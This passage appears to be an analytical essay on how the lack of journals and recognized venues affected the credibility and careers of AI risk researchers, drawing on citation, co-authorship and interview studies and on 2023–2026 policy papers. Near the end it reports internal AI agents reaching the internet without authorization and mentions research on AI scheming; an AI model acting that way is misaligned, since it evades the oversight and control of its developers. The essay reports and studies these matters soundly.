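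In the same model, citations also vary widely for reasons unrelated to preprints. Feldman and colleagues measured an author's standing by the h-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each. Papers whose best-known author had an h-index of 42 or more got about 2.9 times as many citations as papers whose best-known author had 6 or less. Papers at CVPR, a computer vision conference, got about eight times as many as papers at SODA, an algorithms conference, when the other factors were equal. Algorithm theorists have fewer colleagues, who publish less, so the gap doesn't mean their papers are eight times worse. If citations differ this much within computer science, they are a poor way to compare the influence of a philosopher with that of a machine-learning researcher.

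Church and colleagues came closer to measuring how venue affects citations. They tested what best predicted later citations for 3,710 papers from 2016, drawn from a collection of language-processing work from conferences, workshops and a journal. Citations in the year after publication had a correlation of 0.81 with citations three years after that, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. No individual venue had a correlation above 0.14. Results were similar for about a million biomedical papers. Church and colleagues conclude that the effect of venue is small and "lacks robustness", because the order of the venues changed from year to year.

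They have good evidence that venue is a poor predictor of how an individual paper will do, but weaker evidence that venues don't matter. In the same collection, papers from the main conference averaged 18.7 citations in their fourth year, and workshop papers averaged 3.8. The correlation is low because papers within each venue vary so much. The median at the main conference was only 5, so a few very popular papers account for much of the average. The main conference also gets better papers, so the difference in averages doesn't measure what the venue adds.

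Comparing venue and early citations in one model, as Church and colleagues also do, has a further problem. A prominent conference may bring a paper more readers in its first year, and some of them will cite it. The model then attributes the paper's later success to those early citations rather than to the conference that led to them, so the true effect of venue could be larger than the one they report.

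Peer reviewers don't seem very good at predicting citations. Church and colleagues mention that a follow-up to the 2014 NeurIPS experiment found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers. So if a conference narrowly rejects a paper, its author has no strong reason to expect that people will ignore it.

Church and colleagues suggest that conference program committees concentrate on papers that have already attracted citations, along with papers nominated by thesis advisers and established researchers in industry. This would save reviewers a lot of work, but it would work badly for an unknown cross-disciplinary author. Her paper has few early readers because it doesn't belong to a field, and her adviser may never have attended the conference. Church and colleagues acknowledge that some papers, known as "sleeping beauties", go unnoticed for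 years before becoming highly cited, and that their proposal could further favor those who already have an advantage.

The most prominent authors probably lost few citations for lack of a recognized venue. Less-known authors may have lost more, because readers who have never heard of an author have little besides the venue to judge a paper by. But the studies of venue and preprints cover computer science, language processing and biomedicine, and the authors they studied were not choosing between a law review and a forum.

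### Who might be citing whom

Citation totals also don't show who cited a paper, which matters for work meant to persuade people in another field. If 300 researchers cite a paper on AI liability and all of them already worry about AI risk, the author hasn't reached the lawyers she was writing for.

Roytburg and Miller studied the related question of who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. By their keywords, 2,874 of these were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 about both. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people from the same field.

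The 83.1% figure probably makes the division look sharper than it is. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with one another, and ethics researchers 68.2%. These two shares combine to exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups. So the calculation seems either to have left out the authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, or to have assigned each of them to a side.

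Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people hold the two communities together. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration would exist even without a division between safety and ethics, because a few authors in any such network have a very large number of co-authors.

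Their best evidence of separation shows a real but not enormous gap. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were random.

The co-authorship data don't show who reads or cites whom. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because they consider citations a noisy signal. An ethics researcher, for example, can cite a safety paper to attack it. Roytburg and Miller also accept that people who never work together may still influence each other. The data exclude journals and preprints, so they miss most of what philosophers and lawyers write. The division between safety and ethics also isn't the same as the one between computer science and law. Work on AI risk plausibly gets most of its citations from people who already work on AI risk, but co-authorship data can't establish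 that.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's CSET, traces how AI safety was emerging within machine learning. It uses a map that groups papers by their citations and shows how strongly the groups are connected. The same method could show whether papers on AI liability belong with other work on accident law or form a separate group that lawyers rarely cite.

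### What counts in each field

Credit depends much more than citations do on local custom, which varies between universities and countries. People who decide on jobs and promotions may have dozens of files to read, often from candidates outside their own specialty, so they use venues as a shortcut.

| Field | What counts most for a job or tenure | What helps a student get in | What may count for little |
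| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | Papers at selective conferences, citations, grants, letters from other researchers | Research experience and letters, and increasingly papers | Law review articles, philosophy articles |
| Philosophy | Articles in selective peer-reviewed journals, letters, samples of written work | A writing sample and letters | Workshop papers, short conference papers with many authors |
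| Law (United States) | Long articles in highly ranked law reviews, a talk to the faculty | Grades and test scores for the law degree; a record of writing matters later | Conference papers, even in selective proceedings |

A workshop paper is hard to get credit for in another discipline because judging its value requires knowing the workshop. Computer scientists know that workshops review papers less strictly, but they may also know that a particular workshop attracts the best people on a subject. A philosopher on a hiring committee will probably know neither. She may not even know that NeurIPS rejects three in four papers submitted to its main track, and may treat a paper there like a talk at a philosophy conference, which almost anyone can list on a CV.

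A law review article has the opposite problem. It might be ninety pages long and take a year to write, but students review it, which may count against it with computer scientists and philosophers. Law professors consider student review normal and pay attention to the law review's rank, but few people outside law know the ranking.

This makes it hard for a team to find one venue where every member gets credit. If a doctoral student in computer science, a philosopher hoping for tenure and a law professor publish the liability paper in a good law review, the law professor gets nearly full credit. Some of her colleagues may still wonder how much of it she wrote, since many legal scholars work alone. The philosopher has a long article that no philosopher reviewed, and the student has a publication that a machine-learning group may not know how to judge.

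The student does better at AIES, because its proceedings are a normal computer science publication, but the law professor's faculty may not count a ten-page paper there as an article. The team could publish only the one-page abstract there and save the full version for a law review. This would help the student and the law professor, but the philosopher would still have nothing that looks like a philosophy article. He might reasonably refuse to join, or ask to publish the reply about small risks separately under his own name.

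### What fifteen researchers said about preprints

Zhou and colleagues' interviews give some idea of how researchers experience these rules. They spoke for about an hour each with 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction: seven doctoral students, five professors, a master's student, a postdoctoral researcher and a software engineer.

Thirteen of them mentioned visibility as a reason to post preprints. One doctoral student compared arXiv to insurance, because people writing papers need somebody to cite and will cite someone else if your work isn't available. Another said her most cited paper was a preprint of a workshop paper, ahead of her papers in prestigious conferences and journals. She had posted it because the workshop had no proceedings and she wanted to find collaborators.

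Five of the fifteen complained that universities and grant reviewers often don't recognize preprints. So a paper like the student's could be her best-known work and still add little to a tenure application. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), the study's website, states flatly that tenure committees don't count preprints, but five complaints can't establish that.

Others thought preprints had helped their careers, at least indirectly. An associate professor said that an incoming doctoral student had already read one of her papers on arXiv and discussed it with her at the interview. An assistant professor recalled that she couldn't wait long for accepted papers to be published while she was looking for a job. One of her articles took almost two years to appear online after it was accepted. A preprint lets a hiring committee read such a paper, while the acceptance gives her formal credit for it.

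One participant, a doctoral student who works on AI and law, made a complaint very close to the one about cross-disciplinary AI risk work. He said that reviewers from each field often told him to submit to the other. He also couldn't find a conference for three-page policy briefs, so he put them on arXiv and his own blog. His legal interest is social media regulation, not catastrophic risk, but a paper on AI liability could easily get the same responses from reviewers. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether this harmed his career.

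Supervisors also brought attitudes toward preprints from their own fields. One researcher said her former adviser, who was in biotechnology, hadn't allowed her to post her master's thesis. A master's student thought a previous adviser's background in chemistry led him to consider preprints worthless. This could matter a lot to a student with one supervisor in computer science and another in philosophy or law, because the two may give opposite advice about the same paper.

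These accounts are useful but limited. The group is small and mostly students, who know less than senior professors about what happens in a tenure meeting. Zhou and colleagues say the participants had strong opinions about preprints and peer review. The researchers also chose them for their work in AI and human-computer interaction, not for any interest in AI risk.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made nearly the opposite point to Times Higher Education in May 2026, saying that in fields such as computer science and AI, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself bring status. Both views could be right. Other researchers may admire a preprint as soon as it appears, even though the official form a candidate fills in still has a separate line for peer-reviewed publications.

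### What happens to interdisciplinary careers

Two larger studies looked at how researchers fared when they crossed fields, though neither was about AI. In 2017, Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko published a study of almost 900 scientists at American research centers and about 32,000 of their articles. Scientists who did more interdisciplinary work got more citations but published fewer papers. Leahey and colleagues suggest they published less because it takes longer to learn another field and work with people from it, because reviewers make publication harder, or both.

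This is the clearest evidence that scientists can gain citations without gaining credit. A committee that reads the papers or looks at citations might be impressed by a scientist who works across fields, while one that counts publications would prefer a colleague who stayed in one field. If the same is true of AI risk, a new journal would help with the part of the delay that reviewers cause, but a law professor would still need months to learn enough game theory to work on the liability paper.

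In a 2024 study, Enrico Berkes and colleagues followed 154,021 people who received doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013, and measured how many disciplines their early papers drew on. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than twenty years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary group to stop. Those who started out interdisciplinary also tended to become less so over their careers.

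The comparison involves an extreme group, and someone who stops publishing hasn't necessarily failed. A biologist who joins a drug company may have a better job and no reason to write papers. But the pattern is consistent with the worry that crossing fields hurts young researchers most. A professor with tenure can spend two years on a paper that her department doesn't understand, while a student who does the same may have to apply for jobs with no other work to show.

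Salib and Goldstein's experience is consistent with this. Both already had academic posts, so they could risk writing an article that Salib feared nobody would publish.

### Researchers outside universities

Many people who work on AI risk don't need to satisfy a tenure committee. AI companies and nonprofits can judge an applicant by reading her work, testing her or asking people who have worked with her. A doctoral student told Zhou and colleagues that employers in industry are interested in papers still under review, and that it is hard to show them anything without a preprint. He thought that for beginners "even one paper really matters". MIRI kept most of its new results private, so it could not reasonably require its researchers to publish in journals.

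The lack of a journal doesn't seem to have hurt the careers behind the two arXiv papers. Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems*, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger went to work there. But they are among the most successful people in AI safety, and *Concrete Problems* had authors at leading laboratories from the start. Somebody who posted good work on a forum, got no job offers and took up something else would be missing from any list of influential papers.

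A record like this also makes it hard to return to a university. Suppose someone with a philosophy degree spends five years at a nonprofit and writes ten reports and thirty forum posts on AI governance. Another nonprofit might hire her quickly, but a philosophy department would look for articles in journals it knows, find none, and compare her with candidates who spent those years writing them. Even if her reports had shaped a law, the hiring committee would have no standard way to weigh that against an article in *Ethics*.

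She would have a better chance of getting into a doctoral program, because admissions committees expect less from applicants. She could rewrite one of the reports as a writing sample, which professors in the department would read for themselves. She would also need letters from people whose judgment they trust, and a letter from a well-known AI risk researcher might not help much if no philosopher has heard of them.

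## Did the gap cost the field its legitimacy?

Researchers outside a field decide whether it has academic legitimacy. Governments and the public decide separately whether to listen to it, and they rarely ask where a paper appeared. A minister may act on a warning because it came from a Nobel laureate, even if professors in the laureate's own department think the argument is weak.

Academics did dismiss the subject for a long time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most of them wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel about someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. Transformer argues that AI safety researchers escaped the delays of academia by building their own institutions,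 but gave up its inherited legitimacy. (The publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for much of the work it criticizes.)

The lack of journals could have contributed to this. An outsider who reads an unreviewed claim about superintelligence can check it, trust the author or ignore it, and ignoring it takes the least time. The claim is a little harder to ignore if a good journal has published it, because an editor and two referees thought it deserved an answer.

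But Saphra's comparison is about distrust of a community's motives, which having journals doesn't remove. Theologians have many peer-reviewed journals, but these have led few atheists to reconsider. Oxford University Press and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had published work on AI risk by 2010, yet most academics continued to regard the subject as fringe. Perhaps there were too few such publications for them to notice, or perhaps the topic itself put them off.

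### Surveys that count only reviewed papers

Surveys of the literature, which newcomers use to find out what a field contains, can also miss work outside journals and conference proceedings. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a stage in a system's life, such as design, deployment or removal. The search ended on November 1, 2023, and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations outward from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. After screening, they kept 383 papers, or about 14%.

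Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types by the risk each addressed. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails because some of its training data has the wrong labels. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which covers systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and includes the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety research is much broader than existential risk and continues the kind of safety engineering people already do for aircraft and medicines.

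Their choice of search terms helps explain this result. "Robust" is an ordinary word in machine learning for a method that tolerates bad data, so a search for it will find many papers on noisy labels. They dropped papers that gave no clear safety motivation, but the search still favored work on noisy labels.

The choice of databases probably had a similar effect. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most of arXiv, except what the snowballing found, and all of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for some communities. They therefore ask readers to interpret the findings with caution.

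The distortion can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has produced 600 papers on robustness and 400 on catastrophic risk, and the databases cover 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second. A survey of those databases would include 540 papers on robustness and 80 on catastrophic risk, so catastrophic risk would make up 13% of the survey but 40% of the field.

Such a survey could miss the liability paper even if an indexed journal published it. The paper would appear only if its title, abstract or keywords contained one of the three safety words, and an author writing for lawyers might use "liability" and "accident" instead.

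A survey like this can therefore show only that existential risk was a minor concern in the papers that reached the databases, not whether it was a minor concern of the field. It also doesn't show that the missing work was good. Adding forum posts would have brought in many weak arguments along with the strong ones.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also offer a different explanation for the field's trouble with outsiders. They think tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety differently, and may lead people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures. If so, the field lost legitimacy because of its subject rather than its lack of a venue, and a journal devoted to existential risk might have strengthened the association.

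### A community with its own forums, prizes and money

Some critics object more to what the community built in place of journals than to the lack of journals itself. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how this community sustains itself. They treat it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and describe four places where it produces that knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

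Their main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety research on the same forums. Along with the technical work, she encounters ideas from effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally). Someone who follows this path may never meet a skeptical reader whose opinion affects her career.

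Money strengthened the community. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed explains that the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the community's work through his FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors took its grants to get time away from teaching and thought of them as ordinary grants, without looking into the ideas behind them. FTX went bankrupt that year and the fund closed. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve, but by 2024 it was bigger than ever.

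Transformer reports that the field is still closely connected. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI companies' models, came from those companies, and many people in the field are friends, housemates or partners. These ties make it easy to get quick comments from colleagues, but an outsider may reasonably discount a reviewer's praise when the reviewer and author share a funder and possibly a home.

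A study of a community's habits can't show that the community's conclusions are false. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the community in detail, not to test its claims, and the same method would find shared values, favorite funders and recruitment in most academic fields. Their evidence also doesn't suggest that the community suffered politically for working outside journals. They worry instead that its ideas are gaining influence over companies and policymakers before outsiders have evaluated them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, citing their study for the claim that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

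The critics had trouble finding a venue too. The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet. Jenna Burrell, who edited the issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that she knew of many papers about power in AI that were "not really finding a home", including one of her own that a conference had rejected. She asked around for others and collected them. Metcalf recalled that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community or too quick to generalize. The authors then peer-reviewed one another's work.

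So people who criticize AI safety for insularity described the same difficulty that AI safety researchers did, and solved it in much the same way. Burrell and Metcalf may be right that reviewers disliked criticism of their own community. But a skeptic could say of their journal issue what skeptics say of the Alignment Forum, that the reviewers already agreed with the authors about what mattered.

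### Whether open criticism is better than review

Defenders of the forums usually argue that criticism there is more searching than any journal provides. Even Transformer, which is mostly critical of them, says LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely match. It also calls computer science peer review exceptionally bad, because reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere.

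Open criticism has a real advantage when many people read a post. Suppose each of 60 readers has a 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake and saying so. The chance that at least one does is about 95%. Three referees who each have a 40% chance would catch it about 78% of the time. (The percentages are invented, and few posts get 60 careful readers.)

The calculation assumes that readers notice mistakes independently. If they all share the mistaken assumption, 60 readers may be no better than one. Transformer gives the example of LessWrong's past confidence that AI systems would be "rational agents". Krueger has written on LessWrong that such claims lead some established academics to conclude that its users know very little but are very confident. The Alignment Forum's rules don't help, because joining requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't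 enough.

Outsiders used this point in a recent dispute over "scheming", where an AI system secretly works against its developers. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The paper takes the risk seriously but warns that a small, overlapping group writes most of this research, and that people worried about dangerous AI may be too quick to see scheming in ambiguous behavior. This objection is hard to answer through a forum, because the people who would judge the answer belong to that group.

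Some members of the community agree. *Against EA community received wisdom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls high-prestige peer review the best institution ever invented for "collaborative truth-seeking" and argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks a small movement has found something better. However, the author also counts an "alternate track" as peer review, in which everyone with the expertise to understand a claim comes to agree that it is correct, so a preprint or a blog post could pass without a journal. But an argument on AI liability would have to convince lawyers and economists, most of whom don't read the forums.

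Better criticism also doesn't automatically earn more trust. A law professor who finds a post with 80 comments can't easily tell which commenters know the subject or whether the author dealt with the best objection. A journal article doesn't show her the reviews, but she knows what kind of process it went through. Schwarz's published referee report was unusual because it let outsiders see how thorough one journal's criticism had been.

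The community also chose some of this isolation. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities tend to give for not publishing in machine-learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger didn't list rejection as a reason. A new journal with patient editors would help researchers who didn't know how to write the papers, but it wouldn't do much about the other reasons.

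### Who gets treated as an expert

Journals and conferences may matter for policy because they help to set a field's boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these boundaries affect which researchers people see as experts and include in public and political debate. An official who needs advice on AI can look at a journal's editorial board or a conference's program. If work on liability for catastrophes appears in neither, she may not learn that anyone studies it.

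Their list of institutions that fix a discipline's boundaries also includes funding bodies and academic departments. This helps explain how AI safety researchers became recognized experts without a journal of their own, since they had funders, research institutes and training programs. Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships that placed people with Congress. Metcalf considers this a way of crowding out other views. If his figure is right, a legislator could have had an adviser on AI risk in the office and no reason to look for one in journals.

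By May 2024 this community had some political standing. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, sees a sign of its influence in a bipartisan Senate group's AI policy roadmap, which had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. This is weak evidence, since senators can worry about AI risks without having heard of the community, and Frazier himself calls its impact uncertain.

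Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that political discussions of AI safety should include researchers on social harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, as well as researchers on catastrophe. A journal that covered only catastrophe could make the researchers who study it look like the whole field.

### What governments accept as evidence

Government advisers have largely stopped waiting for journals. The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official summary of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. That edition cites preprints and AI companies' own documents alongside journal articles, because a summary limited to journals would describe models that companies had already replaced.

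The first full edition, from January 2025, used an asterisk to mark references published by an AI company and preprints with at least half their authors at one. The asterisk warned readers about a possible conflict of interest, but it didn't show whether anyone had reviewed the source. A carefully reviewed company paper could get one even though an unreviewed preprint by a graduate student would not.

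The report's authority comes mainly from the people who compile it. Experts read the sources, decide which to rely on, and revise the text after comments from other specialists and government-nominated advisers. This is a kind of peer review, but of the summary rather than each paper. The report can help a preprint on AI risk reach a government without a journal's approval, but it can also give the preprint more authority than it deserves, because a busy official will see the report's name and may never open the source.

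An unknown preprint still has to get the experts' attention. If its author has no contacts among them, a recognized venue might determine whether it gets cited.

### The paper that went to *Science*

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* offers the best evidence that a journal helped. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published it in *Science* in May 2024. Besides computer scientists, they included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written the AIES paper on incomplete contracts. They argued that companies were building more autonomous systems much faster than researchers were learning to make them safe, and called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

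*Science* showed that one of the most respected general journals would print a warning about losing control of AI. But it ran the article in Policy Forum, its section for policy commentary, so publication shows that the editors thought the argument was important, not that referees had checked a new result.

The order of events also limits how much credit the journal deserves. The authors had released the text in October 2023, about a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "catastrophic" harm from AI. The *Science* version came out more than six months later, just before the next summit in Seoul. Governments had therefore accepted the subject before *Science* published the paper. Publication may have had more effect on scientists, some of whom would read an article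 in *Science* but not a letter on a website.

### The September 2026 paper

On September 28, 2026, a similar group released *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) without a journal. Its more than 20 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that years of AI progress would happen in months or less, because AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems.

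The argument starts from the work AI systems already do at the companies. At Anthropic, they completed 26% of internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, automating those people's jobs could add the equivalent of millions more workers. These systems could build better successors, which would do still more research. According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), some of the paper's modeling suggests progress could become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation.

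The authors ask governments to place auditors inside AI companies, develop ways to slow an explosion, and prepare for emergencies. They address "policymakers, including heads of government", who do not regularly read machine-learning proceedings.

They released the paper through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, part of the University of Cambridge, and wrote in a personal capacity. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* for Axios, both covered it the same day. Stan also mentions a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Olson calls the paper a white paper and finds Hinton's participation noteworthy, but doesn't say whether it was peer-reviewed. Qubit, a Hungarian science site, says the list of authors gives the paper its special weight, since similar warnings had appeared before.

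So these authors clearly didn't need a venue to get press attention. A journal would have delayed them by months, and the August figures would have been old by publication.

Peer review might still have improved the paper. A referee could have asked how Anthropic decided that a task had only high-level supervision, since the company was measuring its own work. The paper lists reasons why an explosion might not happen. Olson mentions limits on computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. A reviewer from economics would want to know how large each of these is, because together they determine whether progress speeds up tenfold or hardly at all.

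Relying on famous names has its own drawbacks. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that Yann LeCun, whom journalists often group with Hinton and Bengio as the "godfathers" of AI, took no part. Readers who judge the claim by its signatures have to decide what his absence means, and the number of laureates who signed won't tell them whether the argument is sound. Some signatories also hold senior posts at the companies they want governments to supervise. A suspicious reader may think they are exaggerating what their products can do, although they are asking for rules that would restrict those companies.

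The White House didn't agree either, despite the attention. Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca* contrasts the paper with Donald Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly, in which he rejected a "globalist" scheme to control AI and played down the warnings. His stated reason was competition with China, which peer review would not have addressed.

It is too early to say how academics received the paper, which had been out for nine days by October 7. The release also has no comparison group. Alan Chan, the first author, has published at AIES, but Olson's story doesn't mention him. If he and other little-known researchers had posted the same text on their own, it might have had a few hundred readers, and acceptance by a good journal would have mattered much more.

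### What else could explain the change

The field's standing rose mostly before the Alignment Journal began. Judging by the count of papers at ten conferences, computer scientists seem to have accepted much of the subject through venues they already had. But most of those papers were technical, and their willingness to publish a paper on interpretability is little evidence of what they think of a liability rule for catastrophes.

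One rival explanation is that eminent people publicly changed their minds. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and he and Bengio signed the statement on extinction risk later that month. Professors who had thought the subject disreputable now had to explain why two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, disagreed with them. This explanation fits the timing much better than any change in publishing does.

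But Hinton said that the progress of recent language models had changed his own view of how soon AI might overtake people. If capable systems persuaded him, they probably persuaded many less famous researchers directly, and his endorsement accounts for only part of the change. Machine-learning researchers were already divided by then. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of the researchers in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reads the survey slightly generously, because the middle answer covered chances from 41% to 60%. Still, these were mainstream researchers, and very few of them can have been responding to journal articles on the subject.

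The events of 2026 gave outsiders more evidence of AI risk. Stan notes that the September paper cites the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorization. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused harm. It is now harder than it was in 2015 for a skeptic to call an AI system that escapes its developer's control a thought experiment, regardless of where the early papers appeared.

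Other institutions have responded to the same events. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's recent warning seriously but doesn't want it used as an excuse to entrench American companies. According to Shorouk News' *باحث بريطاني*, he argues that it would be reckless to rule out a threat to human control because recent progress has been so fast. He doesn't cite reviewed literature for this.

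Krasodomski also describes a warning that spread without review, a claim that an AI model might bring down the whole internet within a year. The founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dismissed it as a thought experiment presented as a warning based on evidence, but Krasodomski says most of the media coverage met little opposition. So weak claims may now benefit from the field's new standing along with strong ones, and a reporter who wants to tell them apart has few reviewed papers to consult.

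News reports can distort careful claims as well. In September, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called it a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems would emerge within five years, and described conditions under which humans could then lose control. NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* merged the two claims into one prediction. A journal couldn't have prevented the headline, but a critic who reads only the headline may blame the researchers.

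If the missing venue did reduce the field's legitimacy, it most likely did so in the decade or so before 2023, when there were no capable systems to point to and few eminent supporters. Readers then had little to judge by besides the arguments and the reputation of whoever published them. With a respected journal in place, some academics might have agreed to supervise a student or answer a paper several years earlier. To earn that respect, the journal would have needed enough good submissions from researchers who, as Krueger found, often saw no reason to write for outsiders.
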